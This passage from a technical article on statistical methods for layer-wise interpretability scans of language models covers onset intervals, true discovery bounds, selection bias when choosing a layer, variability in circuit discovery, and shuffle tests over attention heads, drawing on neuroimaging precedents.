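|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 22 ms | 32.3% |
| Change-point detection | 24 ms | 5.6% |
| Cluster test | 34 ms | 0.3% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 40 ms | 5.4% |
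| Cluster-depth test | 40 ms | 3.0% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 ms | 1.5% |

The cluster test did better than its weak guarantee suggests, but its onset estimates were still late by more than a third of the time the signal took to peak. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure had the shortest median delay only because its estimates were so scattered that a third came before the signal began. The cluster-depth test, a variant of the cluster test, compares each point in a cluster with points at the same depth in clusters from shuffled data, so it gives a valid p-value for every point. It could be useful for the layers at one token, where a cluster has a clear beginning and end.

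In Rousselet's simulation, the cluster test placed the start of the effect too early far less often than in Sassenhagen and Draschkow's. This may be because Sassenhagen and Draschkow used a whole set of electrodes, which gives noise more ways to join a cluster. A grid of layers and tokens is more like their design than like Rousselet's.

Increasing the number of trials per condition from 50 to 150 shortened the cluster test's delay to 18 ms. Taking the median onset across 20 simulated people left the delay at 34 ms, because each person's estimate was late for the same reason. Averaging the onset layers of several models would probably not remove the delay either.

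Nalborczyk and Bürkner used a similar signal but tested 20 simulated people together. With that much data, the cluster test's average error was 7.6 ms. TFCE, the version that combines all cluster-forming thresholds, had an average error of 32 ms, so its cell-level p-values are a poor guide to onsets. Nalborczyk and Bürkner's own method fits a smooth curve to the whole time course and places the onset where the odds of a positive effect exceed 10 to 1. It had the smallest average error, 2.8 ms, but the simulated signal was itself smooth, which favours this method. Information in a transformer can appear abruptly when one layer writes it into the residual stream, and a smooth curve would blur that step.

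The same study also tried the methods on brain recordings from 32 people as they read. Uncorrected tests and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found above-chance decoding before the stimulus appeared.

### "Significant at layer 14 but not at layer 13"

The maximum statistic and Holm's procedure support claims about single cells, because they limit false positives among cells with no effect even when other cells have real effects. If the first cell to pass is at layer 14, the researcher can say that the signal is present by layer 14, which is often enough for the argument. The signal may already have been present at layer 13, since a test can miss a real effect.

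Suppose the z-scores at one token are 3.3 at layer 13 and 3.6 at layer 14, with a threshold of 3.48. Only layer 14 passes, but the two scores are nearly the same. Rousselet calls it an interaction fallacy to infer from this that the layers differ, because nobody has tested the difference.

Testing it is easy in a patching scan. For each prompt pair, the researcher subtracts the effect at layer 13 from the effect at layer 14 and tests whether the average difference is zero. If the effects vary equally at the two layers and have a correlation of $r$ across pairs, the z-score of the difference is

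$$z_{\text{diff}} = \frac{z_{14} - z_{13}}{\sqrt{2 - 2r}}$$

With $r = 0.8$, this is 0.3/0.63 = 0.47, which is no evidence of a difference. With $r = 0.99$ it would be 2.1 (p = 0.03), because the layers' effects would then vary together so closely across pairs that even a small gap would be detectable. For probes, the researcher can compare which held-out prompts each layer's probe classifies correctly.

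Comparisons between layers need correcting too. A 32-layer model has 31 pairs of adjacent layers at each token, or 620 across 20 tokens, and the maximum statistic can set one threshold for all of them. If the researcher picks any two layers after looking at the map, the family grows to 496 pairs per token. A significant rise from layer 13 to layer 14 doesn't show that the signal starts at layer 14, because it may have been growing for several layers. To claim that the signal was absent at layer 13, the researcher would need a confidence interval there that excludes any effect large enough to matter.

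### An interval for the starting layer

Reporting that "the signal starts between layers 11 and 16" is more informative than reporting that "the signal starts at layer 14". Rousselet obtains intervals for onsets with a bootstrap. Each round resamples people with replacement, then resamples each person's trials with replacement, and estimates the onset again. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography* also used bootstrap intervals for when brain signals began and peaked.

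In a model scan, the researcher would repeat the following 2,000 times: draw templates, draw prompt pairs within each template, and record the starting layer. The interval covers the middle 95% of these layers. Patching scans can reuse the stored effects, but probes must be retrained each round. All copies of a prompt must stay on the same side of the train-test split, because otherwise some test prompts would also appear in the training data.

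The researcher also needs a rule for finding the starting layer. Change-point detection places the start where the average and spread of the test statistics change most sharply. It had the smallest average error in Rousselet's simulation of a single person, but that simulation had 251 time points, many more than a typical model has layers. The method can also return a starting point when there is no effect, so a corrected test has to find an effect first.

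The bootstrap measures how much the onset estimate varies, but not how late it is on average. To measure that delay, the researcher can take the sham data from a calibration run and add an artificial effect that starts at a known layer. Comparing two onsets can also help, because equal delays cancel. When Rousselet compared groups whose signals had the same shape and noise, the estimated difference in onset was unbiased. A researcher could use such a comparison to test whether a model represents a person's nationality at an earlier layer than their profession, provided that the two signals are about equally strong. A weaker signal will seem to start later.

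### How much of a region has a real effect

Some claims, such as "most of the upper layers carry the signal", are about a region. The true discovery proportion is the share of cells in a region that have a real effect. Nobody can observe it directly, but *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for fMRI cluster analysis* (Andreella, Hemerik and colleagues, 2020) explains how to calculate a lower bound.

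Suppose a cluster in the 640-cell scan covers 20 cells at one token, from layer 12 to layer 31. The six cells at layers 12 to 17 have p-values between 0.01 and 0.04. Of the 14 p-values at layers 18 to 31, six are below 0.00007, four are between 0.0001 and 0.00015, three are about 0.0002, and one is 0.00035.

The calculation uses a series of limits, $l_u = u \times 0.05/640$ for $u = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Under positive dependence of the kind that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs, there is a 95% chance that fewer than $u$ of the empty cells in the whole scan fall below $l_u$, for every $u$ at once. If 13 cells in the region fall below the third limit, at most two of them are false, so at least 11 are real. The bound for a region $S$ is the best result over all the limits:

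$$\bar{a}(S) = \max_{1 \le u \le |S|} \left(1 - u + \#\{i \in S : p_i \le l_u\}\right)$$

| $u$ | Limit | Cells within the limit | Cells that must be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000078 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.000156 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.000234 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.000313 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.000391 | 14 | 10 |

Higher limits add no more cells, so the bound is 11 of 20, or 55%. The first row is Bonferroni's method, which identifies six specific cells. The bound guarantees 11 cells, but we can't tell from it which ones they are.

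The guarantee holds for every region at once, so the researcher can choose a region after seeing the map. Layers 18 to 31 also contain at least 11 cells with a real effect, which is 79% of that smaller region. The bound for layers 12 to 17 is zero, so there is no good evidence that the effect begins at layer 12, where the cluster begins.

The divisor of 640 is conservative, and the full method uses a smaller one when the scan contains many effects. Andreella and colleagues also replace the fixed limits with limits from shuffled data, choosing the highest series of limits that 95% of the shuffled maps stay above. This version doesn't assume positive dependence, so it suits two-sided patching scans better. It also often gives higher bounds when cells are correlated.

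These bounds depend on small p-values and can miss a broad, weak effect. Twelve neighbouring cells with z-scores of 2.5 each have a p-value of about 0.012, so the bound is zero even if a cluster test finds them significant. Goeman and colleagues avoid this by calculating the bound from the size of the cluster. For example, the 12 cells might form a vertical stripe in a map where a cluster needs more than six cells to be significant. If none of the 12 had an effect, chance would have produced a cluster this large, which happens in at most 5% of maps. If one cell near the middle had an effect, the other 11 would form pieces of five and six, which chance could easily produce. The lower bound is therefore one cell with an effect, or 8% of the stripe. For a stripe of 20 cells, it is two, or 10%.

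Such bounds can be modest in brain data. In the memory experiment, the four largest clusters had between 6,652 and 8,870 voxels, and the method guaranteed that at least 33–40% of the voxels in each were active. For the cluster of 100 voxels, it guaranteed at least 10%. The method also found activity in the cerebellum as a whole, with a lower bound of 5.8%. The true shares may be much higher.

Hemerik offers similar guarantees for the strongest cells, wherever they are. If 42 cells pass when up to 5% are allowed to be false positives, the researcher can be 95% confident that the strongest 39 include at most one false positive and the strongest 19 include none.

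### Two pathways to the same answer

A statistical location is a place where activations differ between conditions, or where a patch changes the output. It may not be where the model does the relevant computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either unit is 1.

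A common test of an explanation, called faithfulness, is to switch off every part of the network that the explanation leaves out and check whether the output stays the same. To test "$A$ does it", the researcher sets $B$ to 0. The output still equals the input, so the explanation passes. "$B$ does it" and "$A$ and $B$ both do it" also pass. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between $A$ alone and $B$ alone, because they are equally simple.

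The results of patching this network depend on the direction of the patch. Copying either $A$ or $B$ from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0 changes the output to 1, so each unit looks like the complete explanation. Copying either unit from a run with input 0 into a run with input 1 doesn't change the output, so neither seems to matter.

Further interventions can distinguish these explanations, but more data or a stricter threshold cannot, because these results contain no noise. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that only $B$ matters predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation that only $A$ matters. Only the explanation with both units predicts every result.

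This was easy because the researchers knew about both pathways. In a large network, some backup pathways may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation (switching components off), path patching (patching only the connection between two components), new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated activations.

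A patch can also succeed when the copied activation doesn't contain the fact. *TULIP* (2026), a paper on making models forget facts, points out that the model receiving the patch in the usual experiment may already have learned the fact, so its later layers may supply the answer. *TULIP* instead copies activations into a model that never learned the fact. Above a certain layer, that model could read out the answer just as well, which is much better evidence that the copied activation carried it. This layer varied widely from one input to another. A map averaged over prompts can therefore indicate the wrong layer for many of them, even if the confidence interval for the average is narrow.

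### Do patching maps show where to edit?

If a patching map showed where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. It used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore form of patching that Meng and colleagues had popularized, and then changed each fact with ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer.

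At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason may be that tracing had little left to predict, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Because edits succeeded at almost every layer, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

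In later studies, how well tracing matches the best layers to edit depends on the model and the kind of edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. *Behemoth* (2026) found that patching pointed to the first MLP block at the subject token. That block was also the best one for ROME, but fine-tuning worked best on the last blocks. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), tracing effects at the subject's last token often peaked in early layers, where edits damaged the models' general abilities. For two Llama models, the researchers edited middle layers instead.

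*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found the clearest mismatch between where patching has the largest effect and where an edit works best. The study tried to correct answers about facts that change over time by adding one fixed vector to a model's activations. Across layers, the edit's success was negatively correlated with the patching effect in all four models (−0.67 to −0.98). In Mistral, adding the vector at an early layer where patching did almost nothing fixed 45% of test cases, compared with 32% at the patching peak. A likely explanation is that a patch uses an activation from the matching prompt, whereas the edit uses the same vector for every prompt. The change needed was nearly the same for all prompts in early layers but varied much more at the patching peak.

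Other studies found better agreement. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that the layers with the strongest patching effects overlap substantially with the best layers for steering a model towards a task, such as layers 12 to 18 in one Llama model. In Gemma the range was layers 22 to 36, wide enough that some overlap is unsurprising. In *Where Identity Lives* (2026), layers chosen partly by tracing were important for making a model forget particular people without damaging the rest of its knowledge. That study also transplanted weights between models and checked for interference, so the result can't be credited to tracing alone.

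A patching map is a reasonable guide to which layers to try first. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* made its final choice by directly measuring the success of edits at different token positions and groups of layers.

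## Selecting a layer or a setting after seeing the results

After a scan, researchers usually pick the layer with the strongest result and report how strong it was. Using the same data to pick the layer and measure its result, which is called circular selection or double dipping, makes the reported number too high on average, because chance probably inflated the strongest result.

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose a cell in the 640-cell scan has a real effect whose z-score would average 2.5 over repeated scans. The z-score would pass the maximum-statistic threshold of 3.48 in only 16% of scans, and in those scans it would average 4.0. A researcher who reports the effect only when it passes will overstate it by 60% on average.

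### Brain imaging's implausible correlations

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and measures of traits such as anxiety or empathy. One correlation was 0.96. They argued that such values are implausible because measurement error limits how strongly two measures can correlate:

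$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Vul and colleagues estimated that reliability is no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if a trait and the activity of a brain region corresponded perfectly, the expected correlation between their measurements would be only about 0.74.

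Vul and colleagues asked brain-imaging researchers how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had computed a correlation at every voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on noise, with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. With 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass their threshold (p < 0.01), so the procedure can only report correlations above 0.7. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days for share prices that tracked the temperature on an Alaskan island, and found a correlation of −0.87.

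The paper drew several replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), defended testing every voxel as a valid way to find regions that correlate with a trait. Nichols and Poline, in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), called the argument overstated and said the field already knew its main points. Lazar, in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), described the problem as a form of selection bias that is neither new nor specific to fMRI.

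In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul and colleagues pointed out that defenders of the studies had not disputed that the reported correlations were too high. The defenders maintained that the correlations merely illustrated a significance test and that nobody had taken them as estimates of strength. Vul and colleagues answered with counterexamples, including a paper that said brain activity explained 74% of the variation in an ability and a questionnaire only 16%. In the only study they knew of that had been reanalysed with independent data, the correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, which cut the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%.

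Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples and strict thresholds. Suppose a researcher chooses ten brain regions in advance and tests 20 people, and the true correlation is 0.4 in every region. At a threshold of p < 0.005, a region passes only if its observed correlation is at least 0.6. About 13% of regions pass, with an average observed correlation of 0.69. Choosing the regions in advance doesn't prevent inflation if the researcher looks only at the significant ones. A useful precaution in a model scan is to report the effect at every planned layer, with confidence intervals, including layers where it wasn't significant.

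The problem also affects analyses other than correlations. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) applied widely used analyses to noise and found false effects, both in tests of activity and in analyses of activity patterns, the brain imaging counterpart of probing. They also surveyed five leading journals and found that 57 of 134 fMRI papers from one year had double dipped at least once, according to Begley's *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*.

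Reusing data is harmless if the reported statistic is independent of the one used for selection, but two different comparisons may not be independent. In a simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, researchers selected a region because it responded more to condition A than to condition D, then compared A with B in the same data. They found a significant difference (p < 0.01), although the simulation contained no real difference between A and B. The region had been selected partly because noise raised its response to A, and the same noise raised A relative to B. The same thing could happen in a model scan if a researcher chose a layer because it separated lies from truths, then used the same lies to test whether that layer separates lies from fiction.

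*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* adds that removing outliers and splitting data into subgroups can be circular too. An example is dropping the prompts on which a patch had little effect.

### How much the best layer gains from luck

Suppose a probe has no signal to find and the researcher scores it on $n$ balanced test items at each of $k$ layers. If the layers are independent, the expected accuracy of the best one is about

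$$0.5 + e_k\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

where $e_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 2.07 for 32 layers and 3.11 for 640 cells. With 200 test items, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the best of 32 layers should score about 57% and the best of 640 cells about 61%.

| Test items | Best of 32 independent layers | Best of 640 independent cells | Best of 640 cells, correlation 0.9 |
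|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | 72% | 57% |
| 200 | 57% | 61% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 55% | 52% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 52% | 51% |

The random errors of correlated cells tend to rise and fall together, so picking the best cell inflates the result less. If every pair of cells has a correlation of $r$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, which is 0.32 for a correlation of 0.9. Adjacent layers are often more alike than distant ones, so real scans will fall between the last two columns.

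The bias is also small when one layer is clearly the best. Suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 80% and the other 31 have 65%. With 200 test items, the best layer nearly always scores highest, and selection adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to its accuracy. If all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score would be about 86%.

Selection bias is negligible when a strong signal is tested on thousands of items, or when the choice is among a few layers that hold nearly the same information. It is a serious problem when someone reports 58% accuracy from the best of many layers on a small test set. It can also distort comparisons between methods, because a method with more settings to choose from gains more from luck.

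### Choosing on some data and scoring on the rest

To estimate accuracy fairly, the researcher can use nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the templates into five groups, keeping all prompts from a template together, and set one group aside.
2. Use only the other four groups to choose a layer. Train probes at every layer on three of them, test on the fourth, rotate, and take the layer with the best average.
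3. Train a probe at that layer on all four groups and score it on the group set aside.
4. Repeat with each group set aside in turn, and average the five scores.

The result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. The chosen layer may differ across the five rounds, which is useful to report. If the layers are 14, 15, 14, 14 and 16, the location is fairly stable, but if they are 3, 14, 27, 9 and 22, there is little reason to name a layer at all.

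Patching does not require training a probe, so the researcher can choose the cell using half of the templates and measure its effect on the other half. Vul and colleagues recommended the same kind of split for brain data.

To test whether there is any signal, the researcher can use all the data but must repeat the selection inside every permutation, as the maximum-statistic method does. A common mistake is to choose a layer, say layer 14, using the real labels and then shuffle the labels only at that layer. If the probe scored 57% there on 200 items, the result would look significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. But if the layers were independent, more than half of 32-layer scans with no signal would contain a layer that good. Repeating the selection gives a valid p-value, though the 57% is still too high as an estimate of accuracy.

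The strictest safeguard is a final test set that nobody uses until the layer, probe and threshold are fixed. This is the best choice for a deception detector that people will rely on. The researcher should score the detector on this set only once. If they try ten independent versions on a final set of 200 items and keep the best, it will score about 55% even if none of the versions has any signal.

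New brain imaging data is expensive because it requires more hours in the scanner. But a researcher studying a language model can often write or generate another 200 prompts from new templates in a day, so there is rarely a good excuse for scoring a layer on the same prompts used to select it.

### Three probe studies from 2026

The measured bias can be small. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to read properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, at 12 layers in each of 16 models. They divided the words into three folds and, for each fold, chose the layer with the best accuracy on the other two. Choosing the best layer on all the data instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

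This is about what the formula predicts. With 800 examples and 12 independent layers of equal accuracy near 50%, the expected excess would be about 0.029, and it would be smaller if the layers were correlated or differed in accuracy. But Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the selection was not fully nested. They chose the layer for the first fold using probes trained partly on that fold, so the true bias could be somewhat larger than they measured.

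A bias of 0.019 is negligible next to their main effects. For example, at the point where the model is about to answer, probes for the last letter score 0.356 higher than a baseline that uses only simple properties of the word. The same bias would be a problem for some of their smaller comparisons between prompts, where the differences were about 0.02.

The selected layer can also be unstable even when selection adds little bias to the accuracy estimate. When the prompt asked for the last letter, accuracy rose at about 10% of the model's depth and again in the second half. The early rise was similar in all the models, while the late one was much larger in big models. Acharya and colleagues note that the selected layer in small models could therefore be one of the first few. A researcher who compared only the selected layers could mistake a switch between the two peaks for a difference in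 where models process spelling.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, which added a vector to a model's activations and trained probes to find where it was added, had more settings to choose: the layer and strength of the added vector, and the layer where the probe read the activations. The researchers chose settings on data from two random seeds and scored them on a third, rotating the seeds so that each was used once for scoring. The three scores are not independent, because the data used for each score was also used to choose the settings for the other two.

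The study's main result doesn't use this procedure. It follows one fixed setting, which the researchers chose after seeing the whole sweep, through the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model. Early in training, the probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Luck can't explain an early gap of 87 points, but the final gap, and therefore the impression a reader gets of what the model can report, depends heavily on the setting. When the vector was added at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model scored only 37.7% and the probe 83.1%.

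In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others, using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, they tuned the layer, the type of probe, the way of combining tokens and the penalty on large weights for the best average transfer between the five kinds. They then reported transfer between the same five kinds with those settings.

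This is circular, but luck probably added less than 0.02 to the AUC, since most kinds of truth had about 1,200 statements. The tuning could have a larger effect on the comparison between domains. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did poorly on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. This may be partly because the researchers tuned the settings for transfer within the five kinds, not to sycophantic lies. Choosing settings on three kinds and testing on the other two and on sycophantic lies would give a fairer comparison.

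Ying and colleagues also found that training a base model into a chat model made its representation of sycophantic lies less similar to its representation of other falsehoods. In the two Qwen models, they saw this only after raising the probe's penalty from 0.0001 to 1. Holding out data would not resolve this discrepancy, because both results could hold on new statements.

### When the settings multiply

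Patching scans involve even more choices. The researcher has to decide how to measure the output, what to replace an activation with (zeros, an average, or an activation from another prompt), how to alter the prompt for comparison, and how to word the prompts. Four measures, three replacements, two alterations and three sets of prompts make 72 versions of the same scan. If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 46% with 12 independent maps to 97% with 72. In practice, the versions share a model and often the prompts, so the chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

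The maximum statistic can correct for this search too, if the researcher records the largest value anywhere in the 72 maps for each shuffle. A cell that passes the resulting threshold is significant even though the researcher could pick the most favourable version. But the method can only show that an effect exists under some setting, not that it appears in the same place under other settings.

### 7,561 answers about one circuit

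Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often reasonable settings give different results. The study used circuit discovery, which searches for a small set of connections inside a model (a circuit) that accounts for a behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small, and its task was to supply the final name in sentences like the earlier example, in which John gives a drink to Mary. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent auditors using the same software with different settings would reach the same conclusion about a model. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and circuits are one possible source of evidence.

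Mahale varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the way of corrupting the prompts, the metric, the threshold for circuit size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed used to select the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 of the 18,480 planned combinations. The threshold rule returned no circuit for 8,279 of these, so the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

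A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations led to claim $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Two combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The maximum, if all nine claims were equally common, is about 89%. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%). Regardless of size, 47.9% of the circuits were mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers, so two combinations gave different locations 57% of the time.

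No single choice accounted for most of the disagreement:

| What analysts agree on | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |

Circuit size had a larger effect than any of these. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, out of 32,491 in the model. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed overall. At each size up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, while all the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to a single claim. Judging from the counts, these large circuits make up most of the "early and distributed" group, and much of the apparent conflict between early and late layers is therefore a difference between large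 and small circuits.

Mahale also drew 1,000 full sets of random circuits of the same sizes. At equal sizes, 42.3% of random pairs disagreed, compared with 27.5% of discovered pairs. This advantage came from circuits with up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the discovered circuits disagreed more than the random ones, which agreed because of their size. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches nearly every part of the model, and all such circuits lead to the same claim. For the same reason, combining all sizes misleadingly makes circuit discovery look worse than chance, with random circuits disagreeing less often than discovered ones (67.7% against 73.2%).

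The study shows that software settings can reverse a claim about location, but 73% probably overstates the disagreement between careful analysts. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits gave the right answer about 51% of the time. An analyst who required a circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour would reject many of these. The threshold rule also rejected circuits unevenly, so one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The software doesn't include every defensible method, which could make the true disagreement larger. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so.

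### Can different circuits do the same thing?

Two circuits may contain different connections and still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this in five Pythia models that had to copy a sequence of tokens from earlier in the prompt. The researchers used the same discovery method throughout but drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixed sample. They ran the method three times for each model and token sample, which gave 75 circuits.

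The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished them. The tests could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, and they didn't cover individual token positions.

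Mahale's circuits were less interchangeable. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but their overall accuracy would produce nearly all of this agreement by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The median pair shared 4% of its connections. The studies are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mostly varied the method and included many circuits that did the task badly. In both studies, the connections in a single discovered circuit are weak evidence of where the model performs the task.

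Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections found in most runs. They also found that a poor circuit can look accurate when researchers test it, as some do, with every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Seventy teams, one dataset

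In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same fMRI data and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses using analyses they chose themselves. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and the differences substantially affected their conclusions.

This design is suited to a different question from Mahale's, because each team presumably submitted an analysis it considered sound, while a grid of settings includes combinations that few people would choose. A similar study of a language model would therefore give a better estimate of how far experts disagree than a grid can. It would be easy to organise, since the teams would need only the weights, the prompts and a question such as "At which layers does this model represent deception?"

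### Preregistration and reporting every setting

To preregister a study, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results. For a scan, the plan should specify the prompts, layers, positions, metric, ablation method, correction and rule for naming a location, as well as what result would count against the claim. Recording these choices fixes the family of tests in advance and makes later changes visible.

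Acharya and colleagues dropped two findings because of such rules. In their main experiment, a question placed before a word seemed to make its last letter easier to read from the word's own tokens, in all 16 models. They registered a follow-up that would count as a success only if at least 12 models showed the effect and a trivial change of wording had almost no effect. Eleven models showed it, and changing "The word" to "In the word" had a similar effect, so they concluded that the question added nothing measurable. They had also found that the gap between what probes could read and what models answered was smaller in larger models. Their registered test adjusted for the fact that accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the trend was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

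Preregistration doesn't fix a poor measure. Mahale's plan included the pooled comparison with random circuits, which gave a result in the wrong direction. Mahale reported it as planned, then used an unplanned analysis to show how circuit size had caused the result. Such analyses are valuable as long as the researcher labels them as unplanned.

Researchers often can't plan the whole analysis in advance, because they learn which settings work by trying them. They can explore freely on one set of prompts, write down the final analysis, and run it once on new templates. If the claim is about language models in general, they should also run it on a model they haven't used.

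Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running and reporting several analyses when no setting is clearly best. A scan might use two metrics, two ablation methods and three sets of prompts, and the researcher could report the strongest layer for each of the 12 combinations. If it falls between layers 13 and 16 in 11 of them, the location doesn't depend much on these choices. If it is an early layer in six and a late layer in the other six, the researcher shouldn't name a layer until they understand why.

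The share of versions that agree is not the probability that the claim is true. All 12 could share the same flaw, such as dishonest prompts that always contain the word "pretend", and adding near-duplicates of a favourable setting would raise the share without adding evidence. Settings on a grid are also not independent observations, which is why Mahale calculated no p-values across the 7,561 results. The researcher should therefore draw the versions from a short list of choices, each of which they can defend, and fix that list before the scan.

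## Searching attention heads and learned features, which have no neighbours

Some searches test attention heads or learned features instead of layers and token positions. Each attention layer has several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel and add their results to the residual stream. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so a search over all its heads runs 1,024 tests.

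Cluster tests don't work on attention heads, because the heads within a layer have no order. Renumbering the heads and moving their weights with them would leave the model's outputs the same, but it could change the result of a cluster test that joined consecutive heads. Joining head 7 of one layer to head 7 of the next is just as arbitrary. Holm's procedure, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and the maximum statistic don't use neighbours, so they work as before.

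### Shuffling heads within their layers

After finding the important heads, researchers often ask how those heads differ from the rest, or whether the same heads matter for another task. For these questions, each head is an observation, and the natural way to get a null distribution is to shuffle the label "important" among the heads.

Shuffling across the whole model is usually too lenient. Suppose heads in the middle layers have larger weights, and the model also does most of its copying there. The heads that copy will then have larger weights than average, even if the two properties are unrelated within every layer. Shuffling within layers avoids this. If layer 14 has five important heads out of 32, each shuffle changes only which five they are.

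*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used this test on retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in the text. Bayram hid a passphrase in a long passage from a book and asked the model for it. A head counted as a retrieval head if it attended most to the hidden sentence in more than 10% of cases, measured just before the model answered. Masking the 87 retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 other heads chosen at random did not lower it.

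Bayram then asked whether retrieval heads have larger or smaller query weights than other heads. Query weights help determine which tokens a head attends to. The table gives the difference, measured in standard deviations, and the p-value from 10,000 shuffles within layers.

| Model | Retrieval heads | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 42 of 1,024 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47 of 1,024 | 0.07 | 0.9998 |
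| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 of 784 | −0.49 | 0.0003 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 of 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

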